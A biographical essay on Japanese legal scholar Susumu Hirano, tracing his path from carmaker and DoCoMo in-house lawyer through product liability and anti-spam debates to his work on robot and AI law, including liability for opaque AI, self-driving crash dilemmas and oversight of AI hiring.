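# Susumu Hirano: from corporate lawyer to scholar of robot law

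## Who is Susumu Hirano, and how did he train as a lawyer?

Susumu Hirano (平野晋) is a Japanese legal scholar who writes on product liability, internet law and, more recently, robot law, the study of how law applies, or should apply, to robots and the AI that runs them. He is a professor at Chuo University in Tokyo and a member of the New York bar. Readers are most likely to come across his name in connection with AI policy. In an interview, Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 1] Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives* (2026), he described sitting on Japanese government panels, representing Japan at meetings of the OECD (an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries) and joining the study group that recommended what became Japan's AI Act of 2025. Long before that, he handled American lawsuits for a carmaker and published arguments against the kind of law on which they were based.

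Almost all the information about Hirano's early career comes from him and from Chuo, his employer. The dates are probably accurate, but the anecdotes rely on his own account.

### Nine years with the maker of Subaru cars

Hirano graduated in law from Chuo University in March 1984 and the next month joined Fuji Heavy Industries, the carmaker now called Subaru. In *平野晋教授*, the university's feature on his career, he recalled that he had founded a roller-skating club and hardly studied except before exams. He looked for a job mainly because everyone else did, and thought he might try for the Japanese bar if he didn't get a good offer. He got one, so he entered corporate legal work without a licence to practise.

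The company assigned him to international matters. A carmaker that exports is subject to the law of the countries where it sells. If a Japanese car crashes in Ohio, an American court may decide whether the car was at fault, under American rules and often with a jury. American trial lawyers argue the case, but someone at head office has to instruct them, find the engineering records and tell management what a loss would cost. Hirano remembered exchanging daily faxes with the American in-house lawyer at the US subsidiary, travelling on business, managing lawsuits abroad and negotiating contracts with foreign companies. A shorter profile, Chuo University's *平野 晋 Susumu Hirano*, specifically mentions product liability suits as part of the job.

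He also remembered a blunt personnel policy under which people who could not speak English fell behind those who could. He spent his time outside work studying English and passed the top grade of Eiken, a standard Japanese test of the language. His superior then set up a study-abroad program with him in mind. Hirano was its first participant, but he had to get into law school on his own.

### Cornell and the law journal

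Chuo University's staff profile, *HIRANO Susumu*, lists him as Fuji Heavy's overseas legal trainee from July 1989 to August 1991. He first took an orientation course at Georgetown University in Washington, then attended Cornell Law School in New York State, where he completed an LL.M. (a one-year master's degree in law) in May 1990. He passed the New York bar examination that year and joined the bar in April 1991.

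In March 1990, while he was still a master's student, Hirano joined three other Japanese speakers at a lunch meeting of Cornell's International Law Society to explain what legal departments do in Japanese manufacturing firms. He spoke about international disputes. The group also covered company structure, contract work and a breach of COCOM, the Cold War system of controls on exports to communist countries.

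Fuji Heavy had given Hirano two years, and he met his goals in one. He used the second to try for a place on the *Cornell International Law Journal*. Students edit most American law journals, and courts and large law firms give a lot of weight to a place on one. Hirano said that the rules had only just changed to let foreign students compete, and that probably no Japanese student had got in before him. As an associate, he checked and corrected articles that professors had submitted. He also wrote a scholarly article of his own, which the journal would print only if it passed review. By his account, writers must trace every claim to a source and, as a rule, leave out any claim that has none. He found the work very hard but, to his surprise, grew fond of writing.

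After a summer clerkship in the Los Angeles office of the law firm Morgan, Lewis & Bockius, he returned to Fuji Heavy's legal department, where he stayed until August 1993. He published a great deal while working there full-time. In May 1992 he began a serial introduction to American tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as injury through carelessness) in a Japanese business-law journal, and by January 1994 it had reached its seventeenth part. He also lectured on American product liability to junior judges in Yokohama.

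### Carelessness, defects and a hot telephone

Product liability is the legal responsibility of a maker or seller for harm that a defective product causes. The central question in the disputes Hirano joined is what the injured person has to prove. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes a Japanese product liability case in which someone suffered a low-temperature burn after using a mobile phone for a long time inside a kotatsu, a heated table.

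Under a negligence rule, the owner of such a phone must prove that the maker was careless, meaning that its engineers or inspectors failed to do what a reasonable company would have done. This is difficult because the maker holds most of the evidence. Under strict liability, the owner only has to prove that the phone was defective and that the defect caused the burn.

The whole argument then depends on what "defective" means. A phone that leaves the factory with a badly sealed battery has a manufacturing defect, which comparing it with other phones of the same model will usually reveal. If every phone of the model runs too hot, the defect is in the design. Comparison doesn't help then, because each phone is exactly what the maker intended, so a court needs another test. One option is the reasonable alternative design (RAD) test, under which a design is defective if a feasible alternative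 would have reduced the danger at acceptable cost.

Say that a heat sensor would add 50 yen to the price of each phone. Without it, one phone in 100,000 causes a burn, and the burn costs its victim 10 million yen. The expected harm per phone is then 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 yen. The sensor costs less than the harm it prevents, so a phone without one is defective. At 300 yen the answer would flip, at least if money were all that counted. (Real courts also weigh usefulness, appearance, the warnings that came with the product and much else.)

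American judges have long used the same comparison to decide whether a person was negligent, weighing the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the loss. Hirano devoted two parts of his tort series to this test, usually called the calculus of risk. A law may therefore nominally impose strict liability for all defects but still judge designs by a standard very close to fault. Gray (1991), an American comparative lawyer lecturing in Japan, said that American law was firmly strict about manufacturing defects but tended to judge designs by traditional negligence standards. He expected European law to end up doing the same.

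### An argument from inside a manufacturer

Hirano's first scholarly argument was against strict liability. Between July and October 1991 he published a four-part series whose title translates as "The harms of strict product liability and a proposal for a compensation system that does not rely on litigation". He had New Zealand's no-fault scheme in mind. Kai explains in *ニュージーランドにおける医療事故と被害者の救済*, a study of medical accidents, that the scheme compensates victims whether or not anyone was negligent. Injured people draw on a public fund and mostly give up the right to sue for compensation. In June 1992 Hirano presented the idea to the Japan Chemical Industry Association. According to his Chuo University profile, he described New Zealand's system as the most advanced and comprehensive of its kind, proposed that Japan apply it, and explained the faults of systems that rely on litigation.

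Hirano's 34-page article from his year on the journal, *Drafts of the Japanese Strict Product Liability Code*, appeared in 1992. By then, several groups in Japan had proposed drafts of a statute, and Hirano expressed his worry about them in the subtitle, "Shall Japanese Manufacturers Also Become the Insurers of Their Products?"

The word "insurer" implies a criticism here, one familiar from American tort law. Critics argue that if a maker must pay even for harm that no reasonable care would have prevented, it will raise its prices to cover the payments it expects. Every buyer then in effect pays a small insurance premium, and the few who are injured collect. This insurance is expensive because each claim has to go through lawyers and perhaps a jury, and buyers cannot decline it. It is also oddly narrow, since it covers a person injured by a faulty ladder but not one who falls off a sound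 ladder. The critics conclude that a society that wants to insure people against accidents should do so directly. Hirano's New Zealand proposal is a natural next step.

(The order of publication is a small puzzle. Hirano told Chuo University that a Japanese law magazine offered to run his Cornell article in Japanese after the journal had accepted it, and that it came out there as a series. The 1991 series fits by subject, but it ran before the Cornell article's 1992 publication date. Either the offer came well ahead of print or he meant something else.)

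There are good replies to the objection. The California Supreme Court, which established strict liability for defective products in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* in 1963, wanted makers to bear these costs, reasoning that injured people are powerless to protect themselves. It considered spreading the losses a benefit. A public fund can also weaken a maker's incentive to make its products safe. In the phone example, if the fund pays for every burn, the maker saves 50 yen by leaving out the sensor and loses little, unless the fund charges dangerous makers more or a regulator steps in.

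By the end of 1992 Hirano had found a second line of argument in a recent proposal by two American law professors, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, to rewrite section 402A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. A Restatement is an unofficial but influential summary of American case law, and strict product liability had spread across the country through section 402A. Hirano published a shortened Japanese translation of the proposal in December 1992 and a full one from May 1993. According to his profile, he valued the proposal because it offered a standard of defect close to negligence instead of pure liability without fault. Henderson and Twerski later drafted the third Restatement on product liability, which centres on the RAD test.

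New Zealand's scheme removes the question of fault and most of the lawsuits, while Henderson and Twerski kept the lawsuits and reintroduced something like fault. A person can support the first as an ideal and the second as a repair, but they are different approaches, and Hirano's titles from these years lean increasingly towards the second. In June 1992 he began a two-part article on design defects and how much safety is enough, and in 1993 he published five more parts on the meaning of "defect".

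He wrote all of this while working for a manufacturer that faced such lawsuits. A member of the panel considering a Japanese statute told The Independent that its main objectors were carmakers, drug companies and makers of home appliances. Hirano's employment is a reason to read him carefully, but not a reason to dismiss him. Gray, who was reporting on American law rather than defending a company, saw the same retreat from strict liability in the United States and attributed it to a growing awareness that consumers end up paying for large awards. Kai, writing about hospitals, also thought Japan could learn much from New Zealand.

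### The case for strict liability, and the Act of 1994

The other side of the debate started from the victims. One lawyer who had campaigned for a product liability statute told NIBEN Frontier (2025), a Tokyo bar association's magazine, that he came to the campaign after representing victims of SMON, a drug disaster that injured nearly 10,000 people across Japan. He was newly qualified at the time and visited the victims at home; many were women of about his mother's age. Scholars had published a draft product liability law in 1975, but by his account Japan did not have one for another twenty years. Until then, a victim generally had to prove negligence. Cohen (1997), in *The Japanese Product Liability Law*, argued that this older system had denied consumers adequate protection.

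Industry's main fear was an American-style flood of lawsuits, which companies predicted would discourage them from developing new products. Tsuboi answered in *On the Fundamental Viewpoint of Product Liability* that the European countries with strict liability had seen no such flood. He added that Japanese firms already built goods for export with strict foreign law in mind, but did not take the same care with goods sold at home. He wrote that rich countries usually apply this kind of double standard to poor ones, and that Japan was applying it to itself. The point probably mattered a great deal to a company with Hirano's caseload. The panel told objectors that the Japanese are slow to go to court over anything, and that the cost of extra insurance would raise the price index by at most 0.3 per cent.

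Industry prevailed for a while. In the autumn of 1991, as Hirano's series was ending, the government's consumer policy council postponed legislation. Yamashita (1992) noted in *製造物責任立法と保険制度*, a lecture on how insurance might support a product liability law, that the council's interim report had only presented the arguments for and against. The availability of a European model seems to have broken the deadlock. Kato (1995) recalled that Japanese business dreaded the American experience but could tolerate a law of the European type. Nishizawa records in *The Legislative Process of the Product Liability Law of Japan* that when a bill finally reached parliament, both houses passed it unanimously.

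The Product Liability Act became law on 1 July 1994 and took effect a year later (Madden, 1996, *An Explanation of Japan's Product Liability Law*). It follows the European Community's 1985 directive and adds strict liability for defective products to the older negligence rules, which remain in force (Nottage, 2007, *Japan*). According to Morgan Lewis, the firm where Hirano had clerked, a claimant must prove that the Act covers the product, that the defect existed when the maker delivered it, and that the defect caused injury or damage. The claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker can still avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, and a claim generally lapses ten years after delivery.

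So Japan chose strict liability and lawsuits over anything like New Zealand's fund. According to Hirano's profile, the Henderson and Twerski proposal on design influenced the drafting of the Act, but the profile is the only source for this claim. The Act's text shows little sign of that influence. It calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that it ought ordinarily to provide, and does not mention alternative designs. Hirano later argued, in *Assault from the Kafkaesque Citadel of Oh'oka Sabaki* (2010), that Japan had chosen a vague definition of "defect" on purpose, and he looked to its legal culture for the reason. The paper's title refers to the judgments of a magistrate famous in Japanese legend for his wisdom.

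## How did he move from company lawyer to professor, and what does he do now?

Hirano left Fuji Heavy for private practice in August 1993, about a year before the Product Liability Act became law. He spent five months as an associate at the Tokyo office of White & Case, an American firm, then joined Ochanomizu Law Offices, a Japanese firm, in January 1994. As the Act approached, he lectured that year to consumer-affairs managers and to legal staff from drug companies. He also spoke to a car-trade council about the role of dealers.

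In August 1995 he published his first book as sole author, on American product liability, with the subtitle "The Death of Strict Liability". According to Hirano's *Curriculum Vitae* (2012), the book argues that product liability rests in principle on fault, and should. He no longer worked for a manufacturer when it came out, which makes it a little harder to attribute his views to his employer, though he had formed them while working for one.

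The next month he went back to company work in a different industry, joining NTT International, part of the group that grew out of Japan's state telephone monopoly. He moved to NTT Communications in October 1999. A year later, at 39, he became head of the legal department at NTT DoCoMo, the group's mobile phone company, with the English title of General Counsel. His work there was broad and included helping to list DoCoMo on foreign stock exchanges, for which he and his department shared a company award in June 2002.

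### A column every month

The new industry led Hirano to write about cyberlaw, the law of online activity. Much of this law concerns companies that carry other people's words, so it matters to a telephone group. In August 1997 he began a nine-part series on jurisdiction, the question of which court may hear a dispute when a website is in one place and its reader in another. That November he began a fifteen-part series on the "hacker ethic" and the idea that the internet could govern itself.

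In June 1998 he began his most persistent project, a monthly two-page note on a court decision about the internet, almost always an American one. The first covered a case in which the court held that America Online was not liable for a defamatory story that it carried but had not written. Chuo University's staff profile lists number 202 in March 2015, which works out at exactly one a month for almost seventeen years. After that he continued the column with American business cases.

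Hirano also wrote a joint article in December 1998 called "What is cyberlaw?", which he later described as the declaration of the subject's study in Japan. NTT's publishing company published his book *Electronic Transactions and Cyberlaw* in August 1999. It dealt with online contracts, the liability of service providers and intellectual property. One of its main cases was *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, in which an American appeal court enforced the licence terms packed inside a box of software. The Korean patent office published a translation in 2000, and the book won an encouragement award from Japan's Telecommunications Advancement Foundation. Chuo dates the award to March 2001 and Hirano's CV to 2000, probably because the Japanese fiscal year 2000 ran until that March.

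### The spam on i-mode

In February 1999 Hirano wrote one of his monthly notes on *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions*, in which a federal court in Ohio held that a sender of spam had committed a tort against an internet provider. The court relied on trespass to chattels, an old rule against meddling with other people's movable property. The note proved useful two years later, when Hirano had to deal with the same problem in his own job.

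DoCoMo's i-mode service offered e-mail and simple web pages on mobile phones. Spam surged after the service passed about 20 million subscribers, and enquiries about spam peaked in 2001, according to slides that NTT DoCoMo (2010) prepared for a ministry working group. IAjapan, an internet industry association, also dates the surge in mobile spam to about 2001. About ten years later, Hirano told Chuo University that customers had complained, the press had attacked the company, and the directors and vice-president had blamed the head of legal at board meetings.

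The obvious remedy was to block the messages, but telephone companies normally may not choose which messages to deliver. Japan's constitution bans censorship and protects the secrecy of communications. A carrier free to block spam could also block speech that it or the government disliked. Hirano, who thought the law was really at fault, said that it could be read at the time as forbidding DoCoMo to block the messages, and that the regulator would not say otherwise.

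So he and DoCoMo's president planned to sue a spammer, partly to show journalists that legislation was needed. The plan was for DoCoMo to win a ruling that accepted restrictions on spam, announce it at a press conference, and tell journalists that many American states already regulated spam. By Hirano's account, the newspapers changed their position and public opinion followed. He then went directly to members of parliament with slides in Japanese that set out American arguments for regulation.

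Press reports from the time support most of this. In mid-2001, Computerworld's *DoCoMo fights back against spammers* reported more than 100,000 complaints since March. DoCoMo had traced up to 30 senders and was seeking a court order against them. Keiichi Enoki, a DoCoMo director, hoped to argue that the senders were disrupting its business and violating its constitutional property rights. He cited Nifty, an internet provider that had already stopped a spammer in court. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, later reported that DoCoMo had won an injunction against a company called Global Networks.

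The legislation came in April 2002. InternetNews, a trade site, reported in *Japan Takes Anti-Spam Steps* (2002) that DoCoMo's concerns had largely prompted two new laws, and that the company had started pushing for them the year before. But one of the laws was also a compromise between the ruling party, which wanted to limit all bulk e-mail, and the economy ministry, which was mainly worried about advertisements for adult services.

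None of these reports names Hirano. Out-Law quoted DoCoMo's "chief legal advisor", who was probably him, but he is the only source for his visits to legislators and the scenes in the boardroom. His column gives his account some support. All six of its notes from June to November 2001 were about spam, and the July note covered the Washington State Supreme Court's decision on 7 June to uphold the state's anti-spam law. The timing fits his account, and he was evidently doing the research he later described.

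### An overgrazed network

While searching American articles, Hirano found the "tragedy of the commons", an argument he later taught his students. When herders share a pasture, each gains the full value of an extra cow but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so they all keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined.

Sending another million e-mails over a phone network is like adding another cow to a shared pasture. Pinsent Masons' *Spammer ordered to compensate NTT DoCoMo* describes a later case over a different mailing. One firm had sent messages to four million addresses that did not exist, and DoCoMo argued that each message cost it 1.2 yen to handle. That comes to 4.8 million yen, nearly all borne by DoCoMo. If the mailing had earned the firm just 100,000 yen, it would still have been worth sending, although the two companies together would have lost 4.7 million. When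 an address did exist, its owner paid to receive the message. At the time, 880 million of the 950 million e-mails sent over the service each day were going to addresses that did not exist.

The commons analogy explains the harm better than it justifies the remedy. A shared pasture suffers because nobody can keep the herders out, but i-mode belonged to a carrier that would gladly have blocked the messages. The analogy therefore supports letting the carrier block messages at least as well as it supports punishing the senders, and it was blocking that raised the fear of censorship.

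The new rules partly avoided this difficulty. Advertisers had to label unsolicited messages as such, give a valid return address and stop writing to anyone who asked them to, and they could no longer send mail to randomly generated addresses. In October 2002 DoCoMo added a setting that let customers block all labelled messages. This did not stop senders who left the label off, and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2014) recorded that spammers had become more malicious and skilful. Parliament had to amend the rules, introducing criminal penalties in 2005 for senders who faked their identity and switching in 2008 to an opt-in system, under which advertisers need consent first.

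American law was also less settled than a lobbyist might have wished. In February 2002 Hirano reported that a Californian appeal court had upheld an injunction against a man who sent bulk e-mail to Intel's employees. In July 2003 he had to report that the state's supreme court had reversed it. (He gave the dissent a column of its own the next month.)

DoCoMo won damages in 2003, when the Tokyo District Court ordered the mailing firm to pay 6.56 million yen. Wireless Watch Japan's *Mass e-mailer ordered to pay 6.5 mil. yen compensation* called this the first such award against a sender of unwanted mail. The legal basis is less clear. Wong (2003), in *Japan's dominant mobile phone carrier wins fight against spam emailers*, described the ruling as the first decision under the new anti-spam law, while the other two reports mention only DoCoMo's losses.

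Hirano doesn't mention that, according to Out-Law, the trouble came from an oversight by DoCoMo itself. The company had built its customers' default addresses from their eleven-digit phone numbers, so software could guess them by counting. In July 2001 it switched to a mixture of letters and digits. Under the reasonable alternative design test that Hirano favoured for products, the old addresses look a lot like a design defect, because a safer design was available and presumably cheap. Product liability law doesn't cover junk mail, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that the directors could have complained about DoCoMo's address design as well as the gap in the law.

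### Leaving at 43

Hirano was already teaching while he worked as a company lawyer. From April 1995 he taught Saturday classes at Chuo's Faculty of Policy Studies, at the request of a former teacher who had helped found the faculty. Between April 2001 and March 2003, while he was running DoCoMo's legal department, he held five part-time teaching appointments at three universities. He taught cyberlaw at one of them, Meiji University, until 2010.

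Then several of the faculty's founders asked him to join it full-time. According to Chuo, a seat on DoCoMo's board was within his reach, and a professorship meant a lower salary. He also worried about losing the thrill of the large legal problems that a leading company faces every day. Japanese executives and officials who become professors often do so after they retire, but he was 43. He said one professor persuaded him by pleading with him to make the move for his old university while he was still young. He wanted to spend the rest of his working life training its students rather than serving a company.

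This account comes from a university feature that ends with advice to students, which is unlikely to include a less flattering reason. But the dates fit, since he left DoCoMo in September 2004 and became a professor in the Faculty of Policy Studies in October.

### Treatises and a new faculty

His long books soon followed. *American Torts*, published in October 2006, is 488 pages long. It first describes the law, from deliberate wrongs to medical malpractice and product liability, and then covers possible justifications for it, including economic theories, Aristotle's and Kant's ideas of justice, and findings from cognitive psychology. The book was also his dissertation, for which Chuo awarded him a doctorate in policy studies in 2007.

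A chapter Hirano published in 2008 illustrates the psychological approach by comparing two American lawsuits over burns from hot coffee. He asked why the jury in one of them, the famous *Liebeck v. McDonald's*, awarded a very large sum. One possible answer from psychology is that people who know an accident happened tend to overestimate how easily someone could have foreseen it. A judge who weighs costs against risks across millions of cups may see the same coffee quite differently.

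Hirano then published the 605-page *American Contracts* in 2009 and a 472-page guide to drafting contracts in English in 2011. The guide is for practitioners, with advice on "shall" and "may", ambiguity and leftover Law Latin. His contract work also overlapped with cyberlaw, as in a 2007 article on people who click "Yes" without reading the terms. He spent the 2011–12 academic year as a visiting scholar at Cornell, where he worked with James Henderson, whose proposal on defective design he had translated almost twenty years earlier.

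Hirano spent more of his time on administration from then on. He was dean of Chuo's Graduate School of Policy Studies from November 2013 to March 2019. For the last year of that term, he also directed the office preparing a new Faculty of Global Informatics, which combines information science with information law. The faculty opened on a campus in central Tokyo in April 2019. Hirano became its first dean and joined the university's governing board that month.

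He is no longer dean. An older research profile from Chuo University still lists him as dean, but his staff profile, updated in December 2025, shows that his deanship ended that October. He remains a professor in the faculty, and Science Portal introduced him as one in August 2026.

His 2025 courses covered most of the subjects he has worked on during his career: international contracts and drafting, law and economics, and the law of robots and AI, the subject of his book *Robot Law*. Chuo University's syllabus *AI・ロボット情報法特論* (2025) describes the master's version of the robot course. Applicants need a law degree and enough English to read American articles and judgments nearly every week. Hirano questions them on the reading in class, much as an American law professor would. Assignments and contributions to class discussion each count for half the grade. The fourteen sessions range from AI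 in hiring to autonomous weapons. The eighth includes *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 decision about a runaway barge and the classic source of the calculus of risk, which Hirano was explaining to Japanese company lawyers in 1992.

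## How did product liability lead him to robot and AI law?

In January 2005, three months after Hirano became a professor, Japan's economy ministry started a Robot Policy Study Group to help bring robots from factories into offices, hospitals and homes. Hirano is on the group's final list of 30 members, apparently as the only lawyer. Most of the others were engineers or executives, including the presidents of the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa and a vice-president of Fuji Heavy, his first employer. Fuji Heavy now made cleaning robots as well as cars, and both could collide with people.

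### Robots without fences

Japan shipped 577 billion yen's worth of industrial robots in 2004, while the market for all other robots was worth about 7 billion yen, according to the group's report, *ロボット政策研究会 報告書* (2006). Factories prevented accidents with industrial robots mainly by keeping people away from them, which doesn't work for a robot that cleans an office. Makers had tried out such robots among the public at the 2005 World Expo in Aichi, with no accidents in six months. But nobody had settled how makers, software suppliers, users and insurers would share responsibility for an accident.

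The report gave robot makers two duties. Before selling a robot, they had to take the best safety measures that current knowledge allowed. If those measures could not have prevented an accident, they had to ensure that the victim was compensated, normally through insurance. The second duty comes close to making manufacturers the insurers of their products, an idea Hirano had opposed in 1992. But the report added that a maker that had met the first duty should not face unlimited claims.

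The group thought makers of service robots ran about the same risk of lawsuits as makers of cars or home appliances. Its legal appendix, which draws on material by the lawyer Masahiro Kobayashi, was stricter about what counts as a defect. The maker of a home robot must expect dust on the sensors, a stove in the room and children climbing on the machine. If a cleaning robot cannot detect a staircase, neither a manual that forbids using it upstairs nor compliance with an international safety standard will shield the maker from liability. The group called for a national safety guideline for the new robots and a neutral body to collect accident reports.

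Hirano's first article on the subject, *ロボットPL* (2006), appeared two months before the report and dealt with robot safety and product liability. According to Chuo University, he and four engineers published a criterion in 2009 that combined the idea of a "critical hazard" with the reasonable alternative design (RAD) test to judge the safety design of service robots. Two of the engineers, Takashi Kabe and Noboru Sugimoto, had served on the study group's safety working party, which Sugimoto chaired.

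The two professions already shared a preference for safer design over warnings. Under the international standard for machine safety, designers should remove a hazard through the design if they can, then guard against what remains, and only then rely on warnings. Japanese and American product liability law set the same priority, as Hirano explained in *AIネットワークと製造物責任* (2018), a paper on AI and product liability. The RAD test helps determine how much redesign is enough.

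In 2013 Hirano claimed that Japanese courts had adopted the RAD test. He sounded less sure in *ロボットの製造物責任*, his slides for a talk in February 2018, where he ended a remark that Japan uses a similar analysis with "(?!)". In a paper later that year, he said flatly that Japanese courts use the test. One case in the study group's appendix gives him partial support. In 2003 a court in Nara considered a school dish made of toughened glass, which had broken and cut a pupil. The court said that a design defect depends on the product's usefulness, the difficulty of avoiding the danger and the effect of safety measures on that usefulness, among other things. It found the warnings inadequate but the design acceptable. The court weighed costs and benefits, but its list of factors does not require the injured person to propose a specific alternative design, which the American test generally requires.

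### The Hand formula, applied to a robot

The calculus of risk is also called the Hand formula, after Learned Hand, the judge in the runaway barge case. It requires a precaution when B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident and L the resulting loss.

Suppose an emergency stop would add 20,000 yen to the cost of a robot that carries medicines around a hospital (all the numbers here are invented). Without the stop, one robot in 1,000 will injure someone during its working life, at an average cost of 30 million yen. P × L is then 30,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 30,000 yen, which is more than the stop costs, so the maker should fit it if it would prevent all these injuries.

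Now suppose that people sometimes trip over a robot that has stopped suddenly, and that these falls cost an average of 12,000 yen per robot. The net benefit of the stop drops to 18,000 yen, less than its cost, so the maker may leave it out. Hirano makes the same point with *Dawson v. Chrysler*, an American car case about alternative designs that create dangers of their own. An American claimant usually has to prove both that a safer design was available and that leaving it out was unreasonable, partly because alternatives can create such dangers and partly because, after an accident, almost anyone can think of a design that would have prevented it.

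The formula needs a figure for P, which is hard to estimate for AI. If the true rate of injury is one robot in 3,000, P × L drops to 10,000 yen and even a perfect emergency stop is not worth its price. A toaster company can look up its accident records, but a company selling a new machine that learns as it works may have few records to consult. In his February slides, Hirano asks whether anyone can foresee an accident caused by an AI that is both opaque and beyond control.

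Hirano pointed out that Japanese courts read the Product Liability Act's defence for undiscoverable defects narrowly. In 2005 the Tokyo High Court denied it to a restaurant that had served poisonous fish. The restaurant argued that no quick and simple test for the toxin existed anywhere in the world. The court held that the defence covers only dangers nobody could have recognised, not known dangers that nobody can remove. Everyone in the industry knows that AI can misbehave, so the defence will probably be of little use to its makers.

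### Who pays when the AI is at fault?

In a 2018 paper, Hirano examines what each principle in the communications ministry's draft guidelines for AI developers would mean in a product liability case. He starts from a gap in the Product Liability Act, which covers only tangible goods, so a robot containing an AI system counts as a product but the AI system alone does not. Someone harmed by a robot's faulty AI can therefore sue the company that built the robot under the Act, but not a separate company that supplied only the AI.

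Connected products make it harder to find the cause of an accident. If a self-driving car uses information from roadside equipment and hits a pedestrian, the fault may lie in the car's AI, elsewhere in the car, in the roadside AI or in the rest of the roadside system. Even experts may be unable to reconstruct why the AI acted as it did, which makes the cause still harder to find.

When a victim cannot identify the fault in a product, the American malfunction doctrine may allow a court to infer a defect from circumstantial evidence. The accident must be of a kind that defects usually cause, and the evidence must point away from other causes. Hirano's main example is a 2013 decision by a federal court in California about a Toyota Camry that had hit a building. The driver blamed the car, Toyota blamed the driver's use of the pedals, and the experts could not settle the matter. The judge refused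 Toyota's request to rule in its favour without a jury, partly because the car's software kept no record of its own failures, so the lack of evidence of a software fault proved little. Hirano took this as a warning to companies that use opaque AI, though he was not sure that other courts would follow the decision.

A maker that loses such a case can try to recover the money from its AI supplier, but it has to show that the AI was at fault, and the AI's opacity may prevent this. Hirano objected that this outcome is unfair to the maker and defeats the purpose of deterrence, because a supplier that never pays for accidents has less reason to prevent them. He compared the maker to the victim of a deliberate mis-bombing and warned that manufacturers might withdraw from useful activities. *AIの法規整をめぐる基本的な考え方* (Morita, 2017), an economic analysis of AI law that he cited, raises the same worry about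 recovery.

The problem is real, but the maker is less helpless than the bombing metaphor suggests. It chose the supplier and can insist on activity logs, testing and a contract that shares the cost of unexplained accidents, none of which the pedestrian can do. If the first claim is against the maker, it has a reason to bargain for these protections, although a small robot company may not have much bargaining power against a large AI supplier. Hirano came close to this answer at the end of the paper, where he suggested that makers press their suppliers to reduce opacity and loss of control.

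### *Robot Law* and its films

Those two weaknesses, uncontrollability and opacity, are also the main themes of Hirano's book *Robot Law*, according to a leaflet for its enlarged edition. An uncontrollable AI does things its makers did not intend and perhaps cannot stop, while an opaque one does things nobody can explain. The first edition, published in November 2017, has 292 pages. The enlarged edition of October 2019, which Hirano's English slides call the second, has 358 pages, with a new chapter on AI principles and much more on discrimination in hiring. A new edition followed in May 2024.

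The book discusses many films. HAL 9000, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, illustrates both weaknesses. Hirano treats the four-year lifespan of the artificial humans in *Blade Runner* as a kind of kill switch. In Science Portal's *The AI Act [Part 2] Addressing the Challenge of AI Uncontrollability* (2026), he said he also uses *RoboCop* in class to ask whether a robot soldier might be more humane than a human one if it were better at telling civilians from fighters.

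Hirano has a legal reason for drawing on fiction, as well as a love of cinema. Japanese courts consider whether a product has the safety that an ordinary person expects, and they have taken public attitudes into account. In a 2012 case over konjac jelly, a chewy sweet, the Osaka High Court considered what consumers thought of the product before finding no defect. People form their expectations of most products by using them, but Hirano argues that the public image of robots came first and influences the machines that companies build. Fiction may therefore be some evidence of what people expect from a robot, though it is poor evidence of what a real one is likely to do.

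### Cars that must hit someone

Hirano began publishing on unavoidable crashes in 2016. His slides use a standard puzzle in which a self-driving car with one occupant meets a bus on a bridge. The car can save its occupant by sacrificing the people on the bus, or save them by swerving into the rail. He reports that Mark Geistfeld, an American law professor, considers a design negligent if it fails to save the bus. Under the Hand formula, losing one occupant is a smaller burden than the likely loss of many passengers. Hirano notes that this is utilitarian reasoning, which judges an act by its total effect on everyone.

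His 2018 paper gives a harder case, which assumes that women are more likely than men to die in collisions between cars. A self-driving car is struck from behind and must hit one of two cars ahead, one carrying a man and the other a woman. It selects the man's car, and he is badly hurt but survives. Hirano asks whether this is unfair discrimination and whether the design is defective, and leaves the second question to a court and the RAD test.

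Germany's 2017 rules for automated driving, written by an ethics commission for the transport ministry, answer part of this by forbidding any distinction based on personal features, so the car may not choose the man because he is a man. Hirano criticized the rules in *SOFTLAW V. HARDLAW*, a set of slides from about 2022. He wrote that Germany seemed to have adopted "absolute deontology", meaning rules of duty that hold whatever the consequences, and that Japan need not share every European value. He also quoted a *Nature* paper on the Moral Machine, an online experiment about such dilemmas. The experiment found a strong public preference for sparing children, which clashes with the German rule.

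But the passage he quoted also weakens his criticism. According to the *Nature* paper, the rules leave open whether a few people may be sacrificed to save many, so they are hardly absolute. The paper adds that governments need not follow public opinion, and many people would rather they did not, since the same experiment also found weaker preferences for athletes over overweight people and for executives over homeless people.

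The deeper objection to Hirano's cost-benefit approach is that lives may not be traded. A surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others with the organs, even though more people would survive. On this view, an engineer who programs a car to sacrifice its occupant makes the same mistake years in advance. A defender of the Hand formula can answer that nobody knows beforehand whether they will be in the car or on the bus. A rule that saves the greater number therefore lowers the risk for most people, who might well agree to it if asked in advance. This is a good argument for counting lives, but it works less well for counting men and women differently, because people know which group they belong to.

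### Students rejected by a machine

Hirano's most recent work concerns a harm outside product liability law. He told Science Portal that the first students in his seminar had taken job interviews conducted by AI and been turned down. When he asked why, they said that they didn't know or that nothing could be done. It troubled him that they accepted this, and he began reading American criticism of the practice. This can't be how his interest started, because his faculty was only six months old when the enlarged *Robot Law* came out with its longer discussion of hiring.

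His criticisms are mostly practical. A filter that rejects anyone with a career gap of more than six months will reject an able woman who took time off to have a child. Critics he cites say that software that scores recorded interviews lacks a sound scientific basis and may discriminate. He also argues that the predictions are closer to fortune-telling than to science, because nobody can check them when employers almost never learn how rejected applicants would have done over a 30-year career.

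The last argument also applies to human interviewers, who don't find out what became of the people they rejected. The case for algorithms starts with the limits of interviewers, who also get tired, prefer people like themselves and cannot always explain their choices. Software applies the same criteria to every applicant, and an auditor can test it for bias by changing the name or sex on a thousand CVs. Research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in the 1950s has found that simple statistical formulas usually predict at least as well as expert judgement. But a flaw in widely sold software can shut the same person out of many companies, whereas a biased interviewer affects only one.

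In March 2024 Hirano published an article on human oversight of AI hiring. Its title names two opposite errors. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it does better than people, and automation bias is the tendency to accept whatever it recommends. Oversight has to avoid both, because a manager who approves every score is not checking anything, and overruling scores on a hunch brings back the problems of hiring without an algorithm.

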